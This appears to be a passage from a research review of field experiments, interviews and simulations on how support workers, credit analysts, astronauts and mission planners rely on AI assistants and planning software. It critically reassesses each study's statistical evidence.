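- Chats were already getting shorter before workers received the assistant. Among those who went on to follow the most suggestions, they had shortened by roughly 3 to 4 minutes, so some of the later improvement might have happened anyway.
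- The reduction during outages was 15 to 25%, larger than the 10 to 15% when the assistant was working. Losing help should not make people faster, so the customers or problems during outages were probably different.
- An outage did not always affect everyone. The researchers studied periods when many chats had no suggestions, so some of the workers may still have been getting help.

The evidence for learning is therefore suggestive but weak. There is also little sign that workers lost skill, since their chats during outages were generally no longer than before they had the assistant. This is somewhat reassuring, but the Theory of Technology Dominance predicts a loss of skill over years, and these workers had used the assistant for months.

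A help desk outage also lasts hours at most, and workers can fall back on colleagues and company documents. The result is weak evidence of how a crew would perform if it lost its assistant for the rest of a mission.

### Complex tools and complex tasks

Williams directly studied the complexity of the software, rather than of the decision, in the records of a large financial company. The company used a decision aid to rate how likely business customers were to default on their debts in the next 12 months. An employee entered a customer's financial details, and the software chose one of many statistical models to calculate a rating on a 27-point scale. The employee could accept the rating or start a process to override it.

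The analysis covered 4,940 ratings from the summer of 2019, involving 250 employees and 27 models. Employees overrode 512 of them, or 10.4%. Williams gave each model a complexity score by adding up its variables, factors and connections to other systems. The scores ranged from 3 to 39. Employees did not see how the models worked.

They accepted ratings from more complex models slightly less often. Around the average, each extra point of complexity lowered the chance of acceptance by about 0.35 percentage points.

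The result is fragile. Williams reports a p-value of 0.041 for this average effect, but from a test that counts only differences in the predicted direction. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.08, above the standard threshold of 0.05. When Williams fitted a similar model in different software, the effect of complexity was slightly positive and could easily have been due to chance.

The analysis also leaves out 10,904 of about 30,000 interactions, in which employees bypassed the models and rated the customer on their own judgement. These may be the clearest cases of people rejecting the software. Williams excluded them because no model had been chosen, so there was no complexity to score. Counting them as rejections would raise the rejection rate to well over a third, and might strengthen or weaken the relationship with complexity.

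More senior employees accepted the ratings more often, the opposite of what the Theory of Technology Dominance would usually predict. However, Williams measured experience by job title, and someone with a senior title may not have rated many customers.

These results concern the complexity of the tool, so they don't show that people rely less on AI advice when a decision is complex. A complex tool can help with a simple task, as when a large language model suggests how to reset a password, and a crew can use a simple one-page chart to diagnose a complex life-support fault. In the trip-planning experiment, more complex tasks made people switch to the AI system's advice more often. Williams's result goes in the other direction, but the two don't conflict, because Williams measured the complexity of the tool and the trip-planning experiment measured the complexity of the task.

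Williams treats task complexity as constant because every employee was rating a customer's credit risk, but also writes that riskier customers would almost certainly get more complex models. Employees may therefore have overridden those models' ratings because the customers were harder to judge, or because the employees had information about a customer that the model lacked. It is difficult to see how the complexity of a hidden model could affect people except through its ratings, and Williams did not measure whether those ratings were right. A clearer test would run the same customers through a simple and a complex model, show each employee only one of the two ratings, and compare how often employees override each model.

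## Randomised experiments in customer chat support

At the software help desk, managers decided who received the assistant first, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues had to argue that these choices had not distorted the results. A company can avoid this problem by choosing at random which workers get the assistant. The workers with and without it will then have about the same skill, experience and workload on average. If one group does better by more than luck could explain, the assistant caused the difference.

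Alibaba has run two randomised experiments on its shopping site Taobao, one with an assistant that suggests replies and one with an AI system that answers customers itself while a worker supervises. A meal-delivery company ran another, also with suggested replies.

### Suggested diagnoses at Alibaba

Taobao customers with a problem first deal with a chatbot, and a support worker can take over if it fails. Workers often have two or three chats open at once. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied an assistant that reads the chat and the order details, then shows the worker a diagnosis and a proposed solution. If a customer asks what has happened to a replacement coat, the assistant might identify a question about an exchange and suggest offering to speed it up. The worker can send the text with one click, edit it first or ignore it.

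For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave the assistant to 2,895 randomly chosen workers and withheld it from another 3,045. All had been in the job for less than a year, and the average was about four months. The data cover about 2.56 million chats, including those from the four weeks before the trial.

Workers with the assistant used a suggestion in 21.5% of their chats, and they sent it unchanged about four times in five. The average of workers' daily usage rates was higher, at 28.7%, because it gives days with few chats the same weight as busy days. About 18% of workers never used the assistant, and 6% used it in every chat.

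Usage differed by only a few percentage points between refunds, exchanges, repairs and other kinds of problem. In a survey of 834 workers five months later, 52% said they tended to follow suggestions in complex cases and 28% said they did in simple ones. Nobody measured how complex each case was, so this can't be checked against the records. Two-thirds also said they tended to follow suggestions when they were busy, but during the trial workers used them slightly less often when they had more chats open.

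### The effect of access and the effect of use

Alibaba randomised access to the assistant, so the effect of access is easy to measure. Researchers compare everyone who had access, including people who never used the assistant, with everyone who did not. The difference between the two groups is the intention-to-treat effect. A company can use it to estimate what would happen if it gave the tool to its staff, but it understates the effect of a suggestion in chats where the worker uses it.

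Comparing chats where workers used a suggestion with chats where they didn't would not solve this, because workers choose when to use one. At Alibaba, the lowest-rated workers used suggestions about twice as often as the highest-rated, so a simple comparison would make the assistant seem to annoy customers.

Suppose instead that using a suggestion saves 20 seconds, and that workers with access use one in a quarter of their chats. Access then saves an average of 5 seconds per chat. A researcher who knows only the average saving and the share of chats can work backwards:

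effect of use = effect of access ÷ increase in usage = 5 ÷ 0.25 = 20 seconds

The local average treatment effect is the average effect of using the tool. It is "local" because it covers only people who use the tool when they get it. People who refuse it might benefit more or less. In the Alibaba trial, access raised customer ratings by 0.042 points and usage by 0.228, so the estimated effect of use was 0.042 ÷ 0.228 = 0.18 points.

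| | Typical value | Effect of access | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | 36 seconds | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Length of chat | 466 seconds | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Customer rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.46 | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Ratings of 1 or 2 | 35% | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Retrials within three days | 38% | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |

All the effects except those on retrials were statistically significant.

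The division assumes that access changes nothing unless the worker sends a suggestion. This would be wrong if workers read the diagnosis and then typed the same idea in their own words. Ni and colleagues tested the assumption on workers who had access but never used the suggestions, and found no significant effects. The estimated effect on the time taken to identify problems was close to zero, which is consistent with the assumption. But the estimated rise in these workers' ratings was 0.039 points, almost as large as the 0.042 for all workers, though less certain. Some of the improvement in ratings may therefore have come from something other than sending suggestions, and the true effect of use could be well below 0.18.

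### Higher ratings, but as many retrials

Access to the assistant saved about 3 seconds in identifying a problem and 5 seconds over a chat of nearly eight minutes. Customers were slightly happier, but just as many came back with the same problem. Because the trial was so large, we can tell that access is unlikely to have changed this retrial rate by more than about 0.4 percentage points.

Ni and colleagues point out that Alibaba did not change its rules on what workers may offer. If a customer has missed the refund deadline, the assistant can help a worker explain this sooner and more clearly, but the customer still gets no refund and may ask again the next day.

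The assistant also changed the conversation. Workers replied faster even near the end of a chat, when the assistant had mostly stopped offering suggestions. Customers wrote shorter messages, sent brief replies such as "okay" more often and uploaded fewer pictures. This saves customers effort, but a wrong diagnosis could go unnoticed if only a photograph would reveal it. The stable retrial rate suggests this did little harm here.

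About 77% of the chats concerned refunds, and a set procedure covered most of what a worker could do about them. A better diagnosis can do little to improve the outcome of such routine work, so an assistant may mainly help workers reach the right procedure a few seconds sooner. The software help desk handled harder problems, and the assistant sped up work there much more. Neither company's results show how well an assistant helps with a fault whose cause nobody knows.

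### Losses among the highest-rated workers

Ni and colleagues divided the workers into five groups by their average rating in the four weeks before the trial.

| Earlier rating | Chats with a used suggestion | Change in rating among workers with access | Estimated effect of access on ratings | Estimated effect of access on retrials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 39% | +0.80 | +0.81 | 0.0 points |
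| Second fifth | 25% | +0.26 | +0.19 | −0.1 points |
| Middle fifth | 22% | +0.14 | +0.08 | −0.2 points |
| Fourth fifth | 18% | +0.03 | −0.02 | −0.3 points |
| Highest fifth | 18% | −0.16 | −0.28 | +0.9 points |

Access to AI recommendations appeared to help the lowest-rated workers a great deal and to harm the highest-rated ones. With access, the highest-rated fifth received lower ratings, and more of their customers came back. These workers were good for their level of experience but were not veterans.

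Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted how these workers handled parallel chats. When using it, the highest fifth of workers spent about 27% longer messaging other customers before returning to a chat, although this result was significant only by a looser standard than usual. Their replies were 9% slower overall, and the delays came late in the chat, after the assistant had finished. Retrials within ten minutes rose by 3.5 percentage points, while later retrials did not clearly change. These figures compare using the assistant in every chat with never using it. At the actual usage rate of 18%, the changes were about a fifth as large.

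A worker in this position might send the suggested diagnosis, turn to another customer while waiting for an answer, and be slow to come back. The first customer, still without a reply, might then start a new chat. Ni and colleagues found no sign that the highest-rated workers received more chats, handled a different mix of problems, or took longer to decide whether to use a suggestion. At the software help desk, skilled workers may have done lower-quality work because suggestions distracted them or because they settled for adequate replies, and the Alibaba evidence supports the first explanation.

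But the disruption seems too small to explain the fall in ratings. In chats from before the trial, a 27% longer absence was associated with a rating only about 0.05 points lower, whereas using the assistant in every chat would lower ratings by an estimated 1.5 points.

As at the software help desk, some of the change may also be a return to normal after an unusual period. Workers were grouped by their results over four weeks, when each received about 37 customer ratings. Individual ratings vary so much that luck alone would typically move an average of 37 ratings by about 0.3 points. So even without the assistant, ratings would probably have fallen in the highest fifth and risen in the lowest.

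Random assignment can deal with this if researchers compare the highest-rated workers who had access with the highest-rated workers who did not, since luck affects both groups equally. It is not clear that the published estimates make this comparison. The model adjusts for each worker and each day, but Ni and colleagues list no adjustment for how each fifth of workers would have changed without access. The estimated effects are also close to the simple changes in the table, and most are lower by a similar small amount. One would expect this pattern if the model had compared each group with the average worker without access.

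The size of the estimates is another reason for doubt. They imply that using the assistant in every chat would raise the lowest fifth of workers from 2.2 to 4.3, above the starting average of the best workers. A tool that suggests a diagnosis and a next step is unlikely to do that. Even the longer absences could be partly a return to normal, because a worker who happened to be unusually attentive for a month would earn high ratings and then drift back on both measures.

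The average effects do not have this problem, because they compare everyone with access to everyone without it. A manager has good evidence that this assistant helps new workers slightly on average, but only weak evidence for taking it away from the best of them. Publishing the before-and-after ratings of the highest fifth without access would do much to settle the question.

### Suggested replies at a meal-delivery company

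Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* describes a year-long experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas with 138 support workers and over 250,000 conversations. Every worker eventually received an AI assistant that suggested replies, but at different times, so the comparison is the same as in the software company's staged rollout. In this experiment, however, managers' preferences did not affect the order. According to the study's *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, workers' experience, speed and workload did not predict when they received the assistant.

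Workers replied 22% faster with the assistant and sent more messages. Other statistical methods gave figures between about 16% and 33%. Customers also ended their chats in a better mood. The researchers used software to score the sentiment of each customer's first and last messages on a scale with a maximum of 2, and the assistant raised the final score by about 0.45. The estimate was lower, 0.28, when they analysed each group of workers by the date it received the assistant. (The workers' own mood is a separate matter, which Zhang and Narayandas, in *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, also studied at a meal-delivery company.)

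Last messages are a limited guide to how a chat went, because many customers simply write "Thank you", which may be politeness.

New workers gained the most. The researchers' model predicts that a worker on their first day would reply about 70% faster, but this figure is an extrapolation. A separate analysis split workers at the median experience of 190 days. Replies became about 36% faster in the less experienced half and 28% faster in the more experienced half.

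The assistant was less useful when the company had already failed a customer. One customer kept receiving the wrong deliveries. The assistant could use the company's database to trace the problem to the opening of a new fulfilment centre, and the company offered credits. The customer said that this was "not a solution" and asked how the company would fix the underlying problem. Better wording could not help with this, because support workers cannot change how a warehouse operates. Across repeat complaints, workers with the assistant gave more information and slightly more sympathy, but no more solutions.

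The assistant had more opportunity to make useful suggestions when customers wanted to cancel. When a customer gave a restricted diet as the reason, it suggested offering a plan with low-fat meals. This may have met the customer's needs, but the company also had an interest in keeping the subscription.

The difference between repeat complaints and other chats is less certain than the Institute's summary implies. The summary says that sentiment "barely improved" for repeat complaints. In the appendices, the estimated improvement is 0.26 for repeat complaints, 0.32 for miscellaneous requests and 0.41 for cancellations. The gap between repeat complaints and miscellaneous requests could easily be due to chance, although the warehouse story makes a real difference plausible.

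The suggestions improved sentiment more in chats that began with an upset customer. This remained true when the researchers excluded chats that began so well that they had little room for improvement.

When a person took over from a failed chatbot and replied very quickly, customers suspected that they were still talking to a machine. Slower replies improved their mood. The researchers suggest that companies could delay AI-generated suggestions in such cases, or tell customers that a person is writing with help from AI. Telling customers seems better because it is honest and does not make them wait.

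Workers were also slightly less likely to use a suggestion after a chatbot had failed to understand the customer. They may have lost confidence in AI, or guessed that the customer had. They used suggestions more often as the day went on, possibly because they were tired, but the rate rose by only about one percentage point for every 20 extra conversations. The count left out suggestions that workers edited before sending.

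### An AI system that answers customers itself

When an AI system writes to customers directly, the worker decides when to step in, rather than whether to send each reply. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied such a system at Taobao over 17 days in August 2024. Alibaba randomly chose 302 workers to supervise it, while 345 others handled all their chats themselves. The data cover 680,676 chats, including two weeks of records from before the experiment.

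The AI system answered only standardised questions, which made up about 6% of chats. The workers supervising it still had to serve their other customers, so Alibaba also used software to monitor the AI system's chats. One program was designed to detect requests the AI system could not handle, and another to detect signs that the customer was frustrated or doubted the service. Either could transfer the chat to the worker. Workers could also take over whenever they thought they should, and then had to finish the chat themselves.

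Random assignment makes the overall effect on these standardised chats clear. They became about 15% shorter, but ratings fell by 0.41 points out of 5. Retrials within seven days rose by 2.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of about 5 percentage points, so they are much weaker evidence of no effect than the data from the trial of suggested replies. When Wang and colleagues analysed the same data by the hour instead of by the day, the rise was 2.5 percentage points and was statistically significant.

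### Taking over for technical problems and for upset customers

Wang and colleagues then divided the AI system's chats by whether a worker had taken over and why. They matched each chat with a similar one that a worker in the other group had handled from the start, based on details such as the type of problem, the worker's record and how upset the customer seemed in their first message.

| What happened | Share of the AI system's chats | Length | Rating | Retrials |
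|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software called in the worker for a technical problem | 44% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software called in the worker for an upset customer | 9% | +50% | −0.93 | +6.0 points |
| Worker chose to take over | 12% | +10% | −0.52 | −3.2 points (uncertain) |
| Nobody took over | 35% | −48% | −0.86 | No clear change |

(The changes in length are conversions of the published logarithmic estimates. Wang and colleagues read these estimates directly as percentages, which gives 40.8% for upset customers and 64.6% for chats without a takeover.)

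Workers finished nearly two-thirds of the chats that the AI system began. After a technical problem, customers spent longer in the chat but were as satisfied as if a person had handled all of it. Customers who had become upset gave much lower ratings and came back more often.

Alibaba did not randomise takeovers, so the comparison does not establish that workers can repair technical failures but not emotional ones. Every customer in the upset group had become frustrated or suspicious during the chat. Their matched counterparts had started in a similar mood, but most may have stayed calm. The gap of 0.93 points therefore includes damage done before the worker arrived, and the upset customers might have been even angrier without a takeover.

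More surprisingly, ratings fell by 0.86 points in the chats that nobody took over, even though neither the software nor the worker had detected a reason to step in and customers were no more likely to return. Weighting each estimate by its share of the chats gives a total fall of about 0.45 points, close to the 0.41 from the randomised comparison. More than 60% of that fall comes from chats without a takeover, and less than a quarter from customers who had become upset. Wang and colleagues suggest that customers disliked how the AI system communicated. If so, improving takeovers would recover only a small part of the lost ratings.

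### Timing and effort

Software called in workers for upset customers later in the chat than for technical problems. Workers who acted on their own judgement also took over early, while customers were only mildly annoyed. Wang and colleagues conclude that early intervention is essential. This explanation is reasonable, but the software is likely to identify upset customers late, because it can detect frustration only after they show it. The worker and the reason for the takeover also differed between these chats, so timing may not be the only cause. Alibaba could test the effect of timing by making the software more sensitive for a random half of workers, though this would cause more interruptions, some of them unnecessary.

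Workers also put less effort into chats with upset customers. After taking over, they sent an average of 8.9 messages in these chats, compared with 10.0 in chats with a technical problem. Based on the workers' messages, a language model classified 44% of the takeovers with upset customers as proactive, compared with 58% of the technical ones. It also scored the workers lower on seeking information and offering solutions when customers were upset, but about the same on empathy.

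In Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, co-author Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu attributes this to learned helplessness, a state in which people stop trying because they think their actions make no difference. Lu may be right, but the gap was about one message per chat, and angry customers may also leave sooner or give the worker less to answer. The measurements do not show whether low effort caused the bad outcomes or whether workers correctly recognised chats they could not save.

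Pay might also matter. Workers earned a quality bonus on ordinary chats, but Wang and colleagues describe pay for standardised chats as depending only on volume. This would give a supervisor little financial reason to spend longer on an angry customer, much as in Huang and colleagues' model of workers whose interests differ from their employer's. Pay alone could not explain the difference between the two kinds of takeover, because it was the same for both.

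### Effects on the workers' other chats

Supervising the AI system seemed to help workers with the customers they handled themselves. Ratings for these chats rose by 0.09 points, and the chats became about 2% shorter. This comparison is randomised, so it is stronger evidence than the comparison of takeovers.

Wang and colleagues think that the AI system freed workers to pay more attention to their other customers. Supervisors did switch away from ordinary chats less often, and their time away from each one fell by 6 seconds, or about 3%. In the earlier Alibaba trial, a reduction of that size went with a rating less than 0.01 points higher. If the same relationship holds here, the reduction explains little of the improvement. Workers may have benefited in some way these records do not capture, such as feeling less rushed.

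The small gain applied to 94% of chats and the large loss to 6%, so ratings over all chats did not change significantly. If both effects stayed the same size, the average rating would start to fall once the AI system handled more than about 18% of chats. But the effects would probably change, because a system that handled more chats might free more of the workers' time, and current models are much better than those of 2024.

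A company could instead employ people who only supervise the AI system. They might notice trouble sooner, but they would spend their days with customers the system had already annoyed, and could lose touch with ordinary support work. Lu suggests giving these supervisors extra training, incentives and recognition. The experiment did not test this arrangement.

### Whether each piece of advice was right

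Randomisation shows how giving workers an AI system affected ratings and retrials, but neither measure shows which advice was correct. Suppose the assistant wrongly tells the customer with the double payment that the second charge will disappear within three working days. The relieved customer gives the chat five stars. The charge is still there on the fourth day, but when the customer comes back, Alibaba does not count it as a retrial because more than three days have passed. A worker who correctly refuses a refund, however, may get one star and a retrial the same afternoon.

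The trial of suggested replies offers one rough check on individual suggestions. At the end of each chat, the worker recorded the type of problem, and Ni and colleagues compared this with the type in the assistant's suggestion. Workers used 22.8% of the suggestions that matched their record and 19.1% of those that did not. Together with the overall usage rate, these figures imply that roughly a third of all suggestions, and about 30% of the ones workers used, did not match.

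Ni and colleagues call this selective use and see little sign that overreliance explains the highest-rated workers' losses. But the gap was less than four percentage points, which suggests that workers barely distinguished good suggestions from bad. Skill made little difference, since the gap was 4.2 points among the highest-rated workers and 3.4 among the lowest-rated. Workers decided in about six to eight seconds, too little time to check much of an order's history.

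A mismatch is not always an error, however. The researchers sorted suggestions by keywords and counted some general phrases, such as "How may I help you?", as mismatches, although sending one does no harm. They also treated the worker's record as the correct answer. A worker who accepted a wrong diagnosis might record the same wrong category, and the suggestion would then count as a match. The true difference between how often workers used right and wrong suggestions could be larger or smaller than four points.

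There is no comparable check for the supervised AI system. Workers would be relying on it too much if they let it give a customer a wrong answer, and nobody recorded how often this happened in the 35% of chats that workers did not take over. Having experienced staff judge a few hundred randomly chosen chats from both trials would reveal more about overreliance and underreliance than collecting another million customer ratings. The staff would judge each chat without seeing the customer's rating or the worker's decision.

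## What support workers, astronauts and mission planners report

Company records can show that a support worker ignored a suggestion, but not whether the worker thought it was wrong, had already typed a better reply or never noticed it. Researchers can find out by asking the worker. Such answers are less useful for measuring overreliance, because people who accept a wrong suggestion without noticing the error cannot report it.

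### Support workers' mood at a meal-delivery company

Zhang and Narayandas studied how an assistant affected workers' mood at the meal-delivery company where they also ran their chat experiment. From January to October 2021, workers ended each day by rating how they felt on a seven-point scale from "very unhappy" to "very happy" and recording whether they had worked in chat, email or phone support. Workers received the assistant at randomly chosen times, and it was available only in chat. Zhang and Narayandas do not state how many workers gave ratings, though 138 took part in the chat experiment.

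Workers with access to the assistant were less happy on average than those without it, because of people who also worked in email or phone support. Those who worked only in chat became happier once they had the assistant. On chat days, workers who used several channels did not feel clearly better or worse than chat-only workers, but they felt worse on days in the other channels, where they had no assistant. Zhang and Narayandas think using the assistant had raised these workers' expectations, so email and phone work seemed harder by comparison. Their interviews with workers supported this.

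The chat records showed faster replies and happier customers, but they could not have shown this problem because it appeared on days when workers were answering emails or the phone.

New workers' mood improved the most. The average worker without the assistant needed more than a year in the job to feel as happy as a new worker with it. This could matter to a company that loses many new staff in their first year.

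The assistant seemed to reduce both bad days and very good ones. It roughly doubled the odds that a worker would rate a day as neutral or moderately happy instead of unhappy. But among days rated at least somewhat happy, the odds of a "very happy" rating fell by about 60%. In interviews, workers said they found solving customers' problems rewarding. Zhang and Narayandas suggest that clicking on a suggested reply may leave workers unsure whether they or the AI helped the customer.

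Part of that fall may come from how the odds are calculated. Suppose a worker has 40 moderately happy days and 20 very happy ones, and the assistant turns 20 unhappy days into moderately happy ones. The odds of a very happy day fall by a third, from 20:40 to 20:60, although none of the worker's days got worse. This effect could explain the whole 60% only if moderately happy days became more than two and a half times as common, so some loss of very happy days seems likely.

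As with a lower workload score, a better mood could mean that the suggestions were good or that workers had stopped checking them.

### Correcting the assistant at a power company

Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant*, interviewed 13 support workers at a power company's call centre in Nanning, China, after observing work there for a week. The workers' AI assistant transcribed each call as it happened, labelled the customer's emotions and drafted the form that recorded the request.

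Workers used the transcript mainly as a memory aid. One scrolled back through it to find an address the customer had mentioned, and said, "I really can't do without it." Another time, this worker's headset failed and the worker could not hear the customer, though the customer could still hear the worker. The worker finished the call by reading the transcript, and had to rely on it regardless of how accurate it usually was.

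The transcription software also often failed with strong accents and with Cantonese, and it broke phone numbers into pieces that workers had to retype. One worker said that in calls of more than 30 minutes, it might transcribe only the first 10 or 15 minutes. These calls often involved an upset customer or many follow-up questions, so a memory aid would have been especially useful.

The drafted forms created more work. The company expects workers to describe requests in its own standard terms, but the assistant produced long descriptions in ordinary language. One team leader said that for a simple request, shortening a draft could take longer than typing a sentence or two from scratch. Addresses needed particular care because the software used them to choose which local unit would handle the job. A window with the suggested address opened whenever workers clicked on the address field, so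 they had to go through it even to correct the address.

A company that counted how many forms began as AI drafts would miss this editing. It might also take an unedited draft as a sign that the worker trusted the AI, when the worker had only decided that the wording was good enough.

Most workers ignored the emotion labels. One said the labels seemed to depend on how loudly the customer spoke, and workers could hear for themselves whether someone was angry. The same workers depended on the transcripts and rewrote the drafts. If a questionnaire had asked them to rate their trust in "the assistant", a middling score could have hidden these differences.

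Qin and colleagues did not check the interviews against records of what workers did. The workers may have ignored the emotion labels less consistently than they said, and they could describe only the wrong addresses they had caught. Three of the researchers were power company employees, and the interviews took place at work, which may have made people more cautious about criticising the assistant. Qin and colleagues suggest that future studies compare how often the software shows an alert with how often workers override it.

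### What spaceflight experts want from a voice assistant

Bensch, Bensch and Nilsson (2025), in *Advancing Intelligent Personal Assistants for Human Spaceflight*, interviewed three astronauts and twelve other experts (engineers, instructors and scientists) for about half an hour each. All of them had used an everyday assistant such as Siri, Alexa or ChatGPT. Several had direct experience with CIMON, a voice assistant that went to the International Space Station in 2018 and needed a connection to Earth. The interviews were mostly about what a future assistant should be like, so they are better evidence of what people expect than of how they behave.

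Several participants demanded near-perfect reliability. One engineer said that equipment in space has to work "ten times out of ten". Another described the voice systems tried so far as "consistently terrible", partly because they were bad at recognising speech. But an assistant that runs reliably and recognises speech well could still give bad advice. A crew member will usually notice at once if an assistant mishears a command, but may not notice a wrong diagnosis until the repair fails.

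In the published quotations, only engineers demand such reliability, while the astronauts discuss how they would control the assistant and see its information. One wanted to have all the data and functions locally, without having to ask Mission Control. Another warned that waiting for a spoken answer could make a person lose track of the situation, and wanted a visual display as well. The third imagined asking for a route to appear inside the helmet during a moonwalk, then having it removed when it got in the way.

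A demand for perfect reliability is also a poor predictor of whether a crew would use an assistant. One instructor thought spacewalkers at the Space Station would always prefer to talk to someone on the ground they knew and had trained with. Another said a crew on Mars would probably need an assistant because it could not have a live conversation with Earth. An astronaut could ignore an assistant on the Space Station but rely on it on Mars without changing their opinion of it.

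Many participants disliked the idea of an assistant that imitates a person. One engineer said it would feel wrong for an assistant to switch to a calmer voice after detecting a faster heartbeat. An instructor was more enthusiastic about using records from training. If a crew member had always struggled with one step of a procedure, the assistant could show a video of that person doing it during training. This help would not require the assistant to infer the person's mood.

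Bensch and colleagues recommend that assistants show the source and confidence level of each answer, so that astronauts can judge when to rely on the assistants. The researchers are developing an assistant called CORE based on these recommendations. The interviews could not test whether such information would help a crew reject wrong advice.

### Trust ratings for Harmony and Playbook

Hilgers, Vanderdonckt and Vatavu (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction in Space*, tested a voice assistant called Harmony with seven analogue astronauts, people who take part in simulated space missions on Earth. The seven, aged 21 to 31, spent two weeks at the Mars Desert Research Station in Utah. Harmony used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model far weaker than current ones. The researchers had first built an offline version, but used the online model during the mission because it was faster and gave more relevant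 answers. The trial therefore did not test the offline operation that Bensch and colleagues' participants considered essential.

The crew used Harmony in one session before the mission and three during it. In each session, they asked it for help with five imaginary situations, such as a teammate with a dislocated shoulder or a fault in the water supply, then rated its answers. Because the situations were imaginary, the trial measured what the crew thought of the answers, not whether they would have acted on them.

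All 13 parts of the user questionnaire had positive average scores. The score for "trust", which measured whether people felt their data was safe, rose over the sessions. A separate score for whether the information was trustworthy fell. The crew could well have thought that Harmony would keep their questions private but give them poor answers.

The confidence ratings are also hard to interpret. Participants' confidence in Harmony's answers averaged 65.6%, which Hilgers and colleagues describe as moderate. The figures for individual questions seem odd compared with the crew's other ratings.

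| What the crew asked about | Quality of the answer, from 0 to 5 | Satisfied at the first attempt | Confidence in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purifying water after a fault | 1.9 | 29% | 69% |
| Learning words in a new language | 2.2 | 71% | 69% |
| Making pancakes from dehydrated food | 4.7 | 100% | 64% |
| Playing a quiz | 4.4 | 86% | 58% |
| Average of all 15 questions | 3.7 | 71% | 66% |

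The answer about water had the lowest quality rating of all 15 but the second-highest confidence rating, even though participants expressed doubts about it aloud. Across all the questions, better answers tended to receive lower confidence ratings (a correlation of about −0.5). With only 15 questions this could be chance, but it gives no reason to think that confidence rose with answer quality. One possible explanation is that participants rated their confidence after asking again and getting a better answer.

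It is also hard to tell why ratings changed during the mission. The later sessions used different questions and locations, and in the last one the crew were tired and wearing heavy equipment. Hilgers was also a member of the crew, and people may be reluctant to give a crewmate's project a low score.

The Playbook study by Marquez and colleagues was larger and took place under controlled conditions, but its 31 participants were mostly inexperienced planners, not astronauts. Astronauts currently follow a schedule made by flight controllers, and NASA wants future crews to be able to change it themselves. Some participants scheduled 24 activities on a nearly empty timeline, while others rearranged one that was almost full. Average trust was nearly the same in both groups.

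Neither participants' general willingness to trust automation nor their scheduling experience predicted their trust in Playbook. Trust was most closely linked to how attractive they found the software, with a correlation of 0.69, meaning the two share almost half of their variation. Marquez and colleagues suggest that designers could increase trust by making software easier to use.

This would be harmless with a tool as reliable as Playbook was in the experiment, but risky with one that makes mistakes. If the software sometimes failed to mark a conflict, a pleasant design might make crews more willing to assume that an unmarked timeline was safe. Researchers could test this by giving people an attractive or a plain version of the tool, with or without occasional errors, and counting how many conflicts they miss. Participants' mood may also explain part of the correlation, because each person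 rated trust and ease of use at the end of the same session.

### Why stated trust can differ from behaviour

In the simulated landings, people gave one opinion of the adviser but decided in each trial whether to follow it. At work, whether people use the AI also depends on what else they can do. The worker with the broken headset could only read the transcript or abandon the call. A spacewalker near Earth who trusts the assistant can still ask a colleague on the ground instead.

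People may also be wrong about their own behaviour. Someone who says they always check an assistant's suggestions may be thinking of the difficult cases, which are easier to remember than the routine ones they accepted without checking. Trust scores may also be a poor guide to whether an assistant helps. Daphne-AT clearly helped only the students, even though their trust scores did not clearly differ from the professionals'.

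Interviews are most useful when they explain behavior that researchers have already observed. For example, if records show that workers rarely use a function, the workers can say whether it is inaccurate, slow or hard to find. NASA's experience with planning software for its Mars rovers shows that usage records can be misleading without such an explanation.

### How planners used automation for Spirit and Opportunity

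The rovers Spirit and Opportunity landed on Mars in January 2004. Every day, a team on Earth planned what each would do the next day. The scientists deliberately requested more observations than a rover had the power or time to make. A planner then had to choose among them and build a schedule that obeyed the safety rules. The team had 19.5 hours to get from analysing the latest data to sending commands.

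Mission planners used MAPGEN, a program that combined manual editing with automatic planning. It was not a language model, but its users also had to choose how much of a decision to hand over. In *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, who built the program, describe how they saw planners use it. They do not say how many planners there were or how often each function was used.

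| Function | What the software did | How planners used it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan all | Built a complete plan from all the requests | Rarely |
| Plan selected goals | Added the requests a planner had chosen to the existing plan | Often |
| Place selected goals | Added one activity as close as possible to a time the planner had chosen | When they wanted more control |

"Plan all" worked well by its own standard, since its plans contained nearly as many observations as possible. But the planner had to present each plan at a meeting where scientists and engineers could criticise it, and then sign off on it. The automatic plans had no obvious structure, so planners found them difficult to explain. Planners preferred to add a few requests at a time and make sure they understood each step. Repeating this produced a similar plan, and they had a complete plan ready at almost any point if time ran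 out.

The planners relied on MAPGEN constantly to enforce the rules, although someone who saw only the usage records might conclude that they distrusted it and relied on it too little. When a planner moved one activity, MAPGEN kept it within the permitted times and shifted others as necessary. The planners also had good reason to avoid "plan all". Scientists had preferences that the software did not account for, such as taking a measurement as near to noon as possible, so the plan with the most observations was not always the best one.

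Few laboratory experiments include this kind of responsibility. A participant who accepts an AI system's answer about a used car does not have to defend it to specialists. Having to defend a plan may protect against overreliance, because people are less likely to accept one they cannot explain. It could also lead them to reject a good plan whose reasoning is hard to follow. Bresina and colleagues did not compare the scientific value of the automatic plans and the plans people chose, so it is unclear how often people rejected good plans.

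MAPGEN's builders considered better explanations the clearest need. When MAPGEN could not fit an activity into a plan, it could list the conflicting rules and decisions, but the list might have hundreds of entries. Planners did not use these lists while building plans; only the developers used them, to find faults in the program. Bresina and colleagues then developed a way to make the lists about a tenth as long. Planners also wanted answers to more practical questions, such as which activities they would have to drop to let the rover drive farther.

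The developers admit that people rarely used the most automated function, which makes their account more convincing than most developers' reports on their own software. The program as a whole was a success. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations* (Bresina and Morris, 2007) reports that planners were still using it more than two years after the landings, and that lessons from it influenced the planning software for NASA's next Mars rover mission.

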